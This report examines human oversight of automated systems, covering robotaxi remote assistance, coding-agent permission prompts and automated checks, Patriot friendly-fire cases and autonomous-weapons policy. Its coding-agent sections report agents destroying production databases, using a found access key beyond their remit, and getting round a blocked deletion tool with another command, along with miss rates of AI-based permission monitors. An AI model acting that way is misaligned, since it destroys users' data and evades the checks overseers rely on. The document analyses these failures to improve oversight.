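In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi braked before hitting her and then stopped, but it wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, and in doing so it dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

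Pulling over after a crash is normally good practice, but a human driver would probably have got out to look before moving, since someone had just disappeared beneath the car. The Cruise taxi should have stayed where it was, as the Mars rover can nearly always do, but Waymo's cars should not have stayed in front of a fire engine.

| Case | What was unusual | What the car did | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
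| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | A woman crossing away from a crossing | Braked too late | Was not watching |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | A person under the car | Pulled over | Nobody was in the car to stop it |
| Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | Hundreds of dark signals | Asked for help and waited in the road | Answered too slowly |
| Waymo, Austin, January 2026 | A school bus loading students | Stopped, asked, and drove on | Gave the wrong answer |

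Unlike the Uber and Cruise cars, the two Waymo cars recognised that they might need help. This is an improvement, but the weak point is now the help they receive rather than the cars themselves.

### Remote assistance in practice

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The workers answer questions sent by the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the car's software determines how to use each answer. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) notes that only a special team in the United States, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car.

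A worker of this kind is neither in the loop nor fully on it, since most decisions need no approval and nobody is watching who could step in. This works only if the car detects when it needs help. Nothing in the recall filing suggests that the cars that drove on in the autumn of 2025 had requested help first, and more workers would not have stopped a car that made no request.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote workers. People often describe what followed as a Senate investigation, but it was an inquiry by one senator's office. Its report, Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that:

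- All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars.
- Only Waymo employs such workers abroad, and it doesn't require those workers to have an American driving licence.
- Average delays in communication, in one direction, ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300.
- Tesla's workers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, while the other companies generally limit theirs to advice.

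The refusal to disclose how often the cars request help is the most important finding, because frequent requests would mean that the cars can handle fewer situations than they seem to. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility objected that companies measure it in different ways, so the numbers could mislead. A regulator should address this by setting one definition, so it is a poor reason to keep the numbers secret.

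Waymo's staffing limits how much human help its cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 700,000 minutes a week, and the cars drive over four million miles in that time. Even if the workers were never idle, they could give only about a minute of help for every six miles. The cars must therefore do nearly all of the driving themselves, though a few seconds of advice at the right moment can still matter a great deal.

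The report's concern about delays is less convincing. It relies on research into remote driving, where a delay of a third of a second can be dangerous because someone is steering. The same delay hardly matters when a stationary car needs only a yes or no. The report raises the possibility that a slow connection or an unlicensed worker could explain the wrong answer in Austin. But the worker was in Michigan, not abroad, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved, so an ordinary mistake seems more likely. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

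Delays of minutes, which San Francisco has experienced, are a different problem. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no one answers. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A rule on how long a car may stand in a traffic lane waiting for an answer would probably do more good than a rule on delays of milliseconds, and it would become more important as fleets grow. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, which would need about 470 workers on duty at the present ratio, and a citywide emergency could still overwhelm them.

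### A low crash rate and strange errors

A driverless car can crash far less often than a human driver and still make mistakes that a human wouldn't. Most crashes come from ordinary human failings such as speeding, drinking, tiredness and inattention, which software doesn't have. Strange errors happen when the software misreads a situation. They are much rarer, and most hurt nobody. Waymo's fault with school buses, for example, led to no collisions that the company knows of.

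The 183 injury crashes in the table already include any caused by strange errors that no human driver would make, so citing those crashes as a separate objection to Waymo's cars counts them twice. Under Brachman and Levesque's rule, regulators would have kept Waymo off public roads until its cars had common sense. If people had driven the same 271 million miles instead, they would have been expected to have about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

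The statistics don't include some harms, though, such as the ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, or a crash between two other vehicles that swerve to avoid a stopped Waymo. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a CNN investigation, describes the same pattern of fewer ordinary risks and new problems for emergency crews. Counting the missing harms would reduce Waymo's advantage but seems unlikely to eliminate it.

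The average also reflects past software. Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles by July 2025, and one update caused the fault with school buses the next month. A human driver's bad habit affects one car, while a bad update or a blackout affects the whole fleet at once. Waymo can also update every car within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers, but the incidents since November 2025 show that a company may wrongly believe it has corrected the fault.

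A reader who replied to Koopman's article asked whether it would be worth accepting more errors in a few rare cases in exchange for many fewer deaths and injuries. It would be if those were the only choices, but a regulator can usually restrict the cars where they are doing badly and keep most of the benefit. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while buses were loading and unloading students, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the software that tracks buses to avoid them.

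The cars' average safety record should decide whether they may drive at all, and the specific errors they make should decide where, when and with what precautions. This is close to Dennett's principle that a machine's authority should match its proven competence. Waymo had proved its competence on ordinary city streets but not beside a loading school bus. Keeping its cars away from schools for a few hours a day would have been a minor restriction, and a single mistake there could have killed a child.

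Koopman suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop or to avoid certain situations. A person who passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence. But Waymo's software drives more in a week than a person does in a lifetime, so a fair system would have to count violations per mile or per bus. Someone would also have to record the violations. Companies must report crashes, but most known school bus violations come from Austin because its buses carry cameras, while Atlanta depends on people happening to see violations.

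## Coding agents and permission prompts

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, long asked permission for most of their actions, whereas a Waymo car requests human help only when its software is uncertain. In a test of how well people answer such permission requests, published by Anthropic in August 2026, 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

### How a coding agent works

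A coding agent combines a language model with a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's instructions on the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work in a cycle. The user writes a request, such as to find out why a test fails. The model replies with an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. A session may include hundreds of these rounds, and the agent normally has the same access to the computer as its user.

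A permission prompt pauses the agent before it acts, shows the user the proposed action, and asks whether to allow it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show only the command, on a single line. That is often too little information to judge the action, because the same command can do different things in different places. On many computers, for example, "~" stands for the user's home folder. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' study tried to delete a file named "~", left out the punctuation that marks it as an ordinary name, and deleted the home folder instead.

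### A deleted database

On 26 February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost two and a half years of homework, projects and scores from an online course platform. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service. He explains how it happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Both sites relied on Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases and records what exists in a "state file".

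1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create it all again. He noticed and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He told the agent to work out which items were new and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old state file to the new computer, so that the agent could use it for comparison.
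4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent then wrote that it couldn't finish the deletion as it had begun and would run "terraform destroy", which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead.
6. The command deleted everything on the list, including the database and its automatic backups.

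Amazon's staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

This was at least partly a failure of common sense. The agent was told to delete only the duplicates, and it had just installed a state file listing things that were not duplicates. A sensible person would have checked that list before destroying everything on it. The agent almost certainly had the information that "terraform destroy" deletes whatever the state file contains, but it failed to apply it. Claudius made the same kind of mistake when it sold Coke Zero beside a free supply.

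Grigorev did no better than the agent, though he saw the command before it took effect and had enough expertise to question it. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate, which would probably have prevented the loss, but he overruled it to save $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested.

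Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges what an action will affect, from "overeager" behaviour, in which it understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. Grigorev's loss looks like an honest mistake. A case at the startup PocketOS was closer to overeager behaviour. According to Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the data and later recovered it, an agent found an access key stored on the user's computer and used it to delete a live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Explicit instructions don't always prevent such deletions. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change anything.

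Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. This supports the fourth premise of the argument for withholding autonomy, that systems without common sense make errors and do not notice them. But people rarely publish a report when an agent notices its mistake in time, so the figure probably overstates how often agents miss their errors.

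### What users do with the prompts

Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, which asked for approval by default at the time. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

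Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) People moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Anthropic sees the rise in interruptions as a sign that users were still paying attention, but acknowledges that they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks. Not every interruption corrects an error, since people said they made 17% of them because the agent was slow or excessive.

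On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. It asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches, and in 11% it was to get approval before acting. This is encouraging, but the number of questions doesn't show whether an agent asks at the right moments, and Grigorev's agent announced what it was going to do when it should have asked.

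Anthropic concludes that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It has a commercial reason to say so, because friction makes its product less attractive. But independent researchers have also found that people pay limited attention to the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 people in software jobs about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

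### A dangerous command among routine ones

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company suspects that many approve without thinking, but the figure alone doesn't show this. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and had them work in an environment built for the experiment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command had no effect. The researchers compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, an automated check that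 uses AI models to decide whether an action may go ahead.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

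These figures may not apply directly to ordinary work. Anthropic was studying its own product and was about to make it the default. The testers had no stake in the code and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably catch more. But real mistakes are often less obvious than the commands in the experiment, and Grigorev missed one that threatened his own data.

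The testers had as little at stake in the fifth prompt as in the sixtieth, so their lack of a stake doesn't easily explain why they got worse. Another possible explanation is that the testers who got through more than 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) finds it easy to believe that the check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

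People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope ones. They saw only 18 prompts, each described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Programmers usually see many more prompts in a working day, with less plain descriptions and a much smaller share of actions to refuse.

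### What a person adds to the check

If a command ran only when both the person and the automated check allowed it, the two together would catch 943 dangerous commands, based on the figures in Anthropic's experiment. That is six more than the check alone, and raises the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16, so people seem to have had particular trouble with the same commands as the check.

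The check would catch far fewer commands if the person could overrule it. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked, which would leave only 137 caught. Yan's study gives some reason to doubt that a warning from the check would make people more careful. In one version, an AI model screened the actions first and referred all seven of the unwanted ones to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action neutrally, so a clear warning might have worked better.

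These values of q, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, can go into the formula for when a check saves more money than it costs. The earlier example assumed one error in 1,000 decisions, a loss of $10,000 per error, 50 cents per check and no good decisions blocked. At $60 an hour, 50 cents covers half a minute of a developer's time.

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Average loss prevented per command | Worth 50 cents? |
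|---|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $1.70 | Yes |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $1.36 | Yes |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | $0.50 | Breaks even |
| Automated check | 89% | $8.90 | Yes, and it costs far less |
| Average tester, added to the check | 0.6% more | $0.06 | No |

A poor reviewer is worth having when there is no better safeguard, but hardly worth adding to a good automated check. If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, even the average tester, working as the only safeguard, prevents just 14 cents of loss per command, which is less than the review costs.

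The last row changes if errors are expensive enough. With one error in 1,000, adding the tester saves money once the average error costs more than about $88,000, and losing a company's main database could easily cost that much. The threshold would be lower for a careful engineer who knows the system, who would catch far more errors than an average tester. Anthropic likewise advises that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

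To follow that advice, users must recognise a high-stakes change before it happens. They will often have no prompt to remind them because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

### An AI that checks an AI

The automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive one can't lead to a bad decision. Grigorev, by contrast, read his agent's explanation and found it convincing.

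The check still has to determine what the user agreed to, which takes a kind of common sense. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which usually does little harm because the agent can try another way.

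Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when the agent's instructions were vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The tasks were routine, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, and the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

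| Product | Unauthorised actions the check approved | After the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the check approved the action. When the researchers added that only the user's own files should be deleted, the check blocked the same action. Giving the checks information about who owned each item reduced misses overall only when the request also stated the rule.

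Whether these failures show a lack of common sense depends on the rule. A new employee clearing out old files would probably guess that a colleague's were off limits. No one could guess some other limits, such as which part of the software the request covered, but a sensible person would see that the request was incomplete and ask. The agents and their checks often did neither. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found similar failures with other vague requests. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed something it shouldn't have or went further than intended.

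Yang and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous requests, so their miss rates don't apply to everyday use. Their results show, however, that the 89% from Anthropic's experiment holds only for obviously dangerous commands. They also found that the three agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs when the users' requests stated the limits from the start. But the researchers took these limits from the answer key, and a real user would have to think of them.

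All three products used a check from the same company as the agent, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. The agent and the check may therefore miss the same problems, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did.

### Approving steps or approving plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to run single commands. They see a plan once, in ordinary language, so they can compare it with what they wanted. Requests to run commands come up during the work and often make sense only to someone who has followed every earlier step.

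People sometimes reject sound plans because they would rather do the job another way, so a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean they catch many errors. Rejection rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system in which engineers approved 82% of plans, and notes that an approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read the plan.

Plans also leave out details that matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the exact form of a later command. Grigorev's plan to delete the duplicates and keep everything else was good, and he would have approved it again. The mistake was in the file that determined what the command would delete.

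Grigorev now has the agent prepare changes, but he reads Terraform's plan and runs the commands himself. The plan is more useful than an agent's description because it lists exactly what Terraform will create or delete. It is much easier to notice a live database on that list than to realize from the command "terraform destroy" that the database will be deleted.

This suggests having people approve the overall plan and check the exact effects of anything irreversible, while an automated check handles the steps in between. This would take little of their time. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a session that now produces 50 prompts would include an irreversible action less than half the time. Someone or something would still have to identify the irreversible actions, but that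 is easier than judging whether every command is wise.

Users also need a way to reject an approach, not just a single command, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish the two. Otherwise an agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, some agents did this when the harness blocked their usual tool for deleting files, and deleted the files with another command.

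Making mistakes reversible lowers L in the formula, the harm from an error that gets through, so it helps even when every reviewer misses the error. Grigorev has turned on deletion protection, keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and has a program restore one every night to check that it works. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Such a system can't take back an email or a payment, so someone would still need to check unusual invoices before an agent pays them.

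## Weapons that select and attack targets

In many of the cases so far, the people meant to catch a machine's errors did it badly. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was an exception. In 1983 he refused to believe a computer's false warning of a nuclear attack. But in Iraq in 2003, American soldiers trusted a computer that mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles, and shot both down.

### Petrov and the five missiles

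On 26 September 1983 Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet system for detecting missile launches. According to the US National Park Service (2020), Oko reported that five missiles had left the United States. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were very tense. Petrov had to decide whether to tell his superiors that an attack had begun, and he judged that it had not.

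Stanislav Petrov told the Washington Post, in an account published by the National Security Archive, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that he had always been told an American attack would be massive, and that Soviet ground radar showed nothing. He couldn't relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should already have landed.

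His main argument was about what the Americans would be trying to achieve, which required no expertise in satellites. Five missiles would have provoked a devastating reply that they were too few to prevent, so nobody sensible would start a war that way. People use the same kind of reasoning when they distrust a stranger who offers them a gold watch for $10. Oko could count launches, but it had no information about why a country would launch missiles, so it could not recognize that an attack with five was less plausible than an attack with 500.

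To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose an alarm is as likely to be real as false before anyone counts the missiles. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, a count this low reduces the chance that the attack is real from 50% to about 2%.

A programmer could have given Oko a rule to treat small attacks as suspect, but that rule would not have helped in the American false alarm of 1980, which showed more than 2,000 missiles. Petrov had a second source, the ground radar, as did the people who discovered the American mistake. He regarded his decision as partly an educated guess, and people remember it because he was right.

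### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

Patriot is an American system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at those classified as hostile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

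Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that as the aircraft began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself but got no answer, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The soldiers saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men on board.

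The inquiry found many contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have been narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of the airspace around them.
- They had no codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used.
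- The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The American investigation found that the crew had followed their rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

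Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that each became more confident because the others agreed.

Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that a person would take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and one of them fired at once. The interceptor searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. If this is right, the officer was in the loop without realising it,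 because ordering the launchers to be made ready in effect approved the firing.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. But those two aircraft were 18% of the eleven targets it engaged. A system that rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can still be wrong in a large share of its attacks when there are thousands of friendly flights for every missile.

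A soldier who knew this would have doubted the symbol on the screen, much as Petrov doubted what his screen showed. But the soldiers had far less opportunity than Petrov to act on any doubt.

| | Petrov | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes | About one minute | Very little |
| Second source | Ground radar, which showed nothing | No direct link to headquarters | Other batteries, which made the same mistake |
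| Preparation | Briefings on what a real attack would look like | Training to trust the system | Training to trust the system |

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that operators must learn when to doubt the machine, but he is pessimistic about how well anyone can supervise it. A general asked him how to keep soldiers alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that, whatever the rules require, an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice if its crew doesn't have enough training.

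### Speed, jamming and swarms

After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get that permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that needed intercepting.

Speed is therefore one military reason for autonomy, as it was for the fighter jet that pulls itself out of a dive. It matters even more when many targets arrive at once. If 40 drones will reach a base within two minutes and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only eight shots before the drones arrive. Despite his criticisms, Hawley accepts that defending against this kind of attack, called a saturation attack, requires a high level of automation.

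Jamming is another reason to give weapons autonomy. Pilots on the ground steer most small attack drones by radio, so an enemy who blocks the signal also blocks the pilot's approval of an attack. With some drones in Ukraine, the pilot picks a target from a distance and software follows it for the last stretch. The pilot still selects the target, but can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so autonomy isn't the only way around jamming.

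These arguments are strongest for defence. An object flying towards a ship at three times the speed of sound is easy to tell from civilian traffic, and a defender can warn friendly aircraft to keep away. A drone searching a town for fighters has a much harder task, because it must tell fighters from civilians, and fighters who are trying to surrender from those who aren't. The enemy also has good reason to create situations that the designers did not expect. The need for speed is a weaker reason for autonomy in attack, since an attacker can often wait.

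### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" human judgment

American policy doesn't require a human to approve each attack. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if a person can override it.

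A commander can exercise the required judgment before the weapon fires, by deciding where to use it, for how long and against what. A ship's captain might switch a gun to automatic for ten minutes because missiles are approaching and no friendly aircraft are near. The captain has exercised judgment even though nobody approves each shot. Leaving the same gun on automatic all day beside a busy airport would be a failure of judgment, even though its level of autonomy would not have changed.

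The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that approval. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

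In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the order gave the Pentagon 90 days and required a review every year. One aim, quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon staff received deadlines for that work in December.

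Whether faster approval is dangerous depends on which barriers are removed. Removing a redundant signature adds little risk, but shortening the tests could add a lot, because rare errors take so long to find. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the Army would have needed about 61,500 flights without a mistake to show that Patriot shot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500. That is more flights than the coalition made in the whole campaign, so no realistic test could have shown this, and a shorter test would have provided even less evidence.

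The vocabulary is another difficulty. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes the use of "autonomous weapons" for several things, which may lead people to argue about a ban without agreeing on what it would cover.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

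The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. He also objected to mass surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values, and a better model would not resolve that objection.

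Amodei's argument about weapons therefore rests on reliability, and it will no longer apply once models are reliable enough. It is close to Dennett's principle that a machine's authority should match its proven competence. It also shares a weakness of such arguments, because someone must decide how reliable is reliable enough, and the statement gives no error rate or threshold. Anthropic presumably knows more than its customers about how its models fail, but the Pentagon knows more about what a weapon has to do. A judgment made in February about one generation of models is also weak evidence about the next.

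The Pentagon's main position was that the military, not a supplier, decides how to fight. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors would never hold "any veto power" over the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials also had their own concern about reliability. They feared that a company with such limits might cause its software to stop working during an operation. Yet the Pentagon also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes. The dispute was more about who has the right to decide when a weapon is ready than about any particular weapon.

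On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Amodei said the government had never applied to an American firm. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the results conflict.

In August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and that the supposed danger had no basis. Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in the military's systems, and it couldn't enforce its restrictions by technical means, since they existed only in the contract.

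On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version. The dissenting judge replied that Congress wrote the law to stop saboteurs, not companies that openly enforce their contracts.

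Anthropic petitioned the appeals court again in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. The judges' rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier and do not settle whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to choose whom to kill.

### The school in Minab

The day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

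A human reportedly made the final decision. The US military has said that people make the final decisions whenever it uses AI tools in the conflict, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human decides, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

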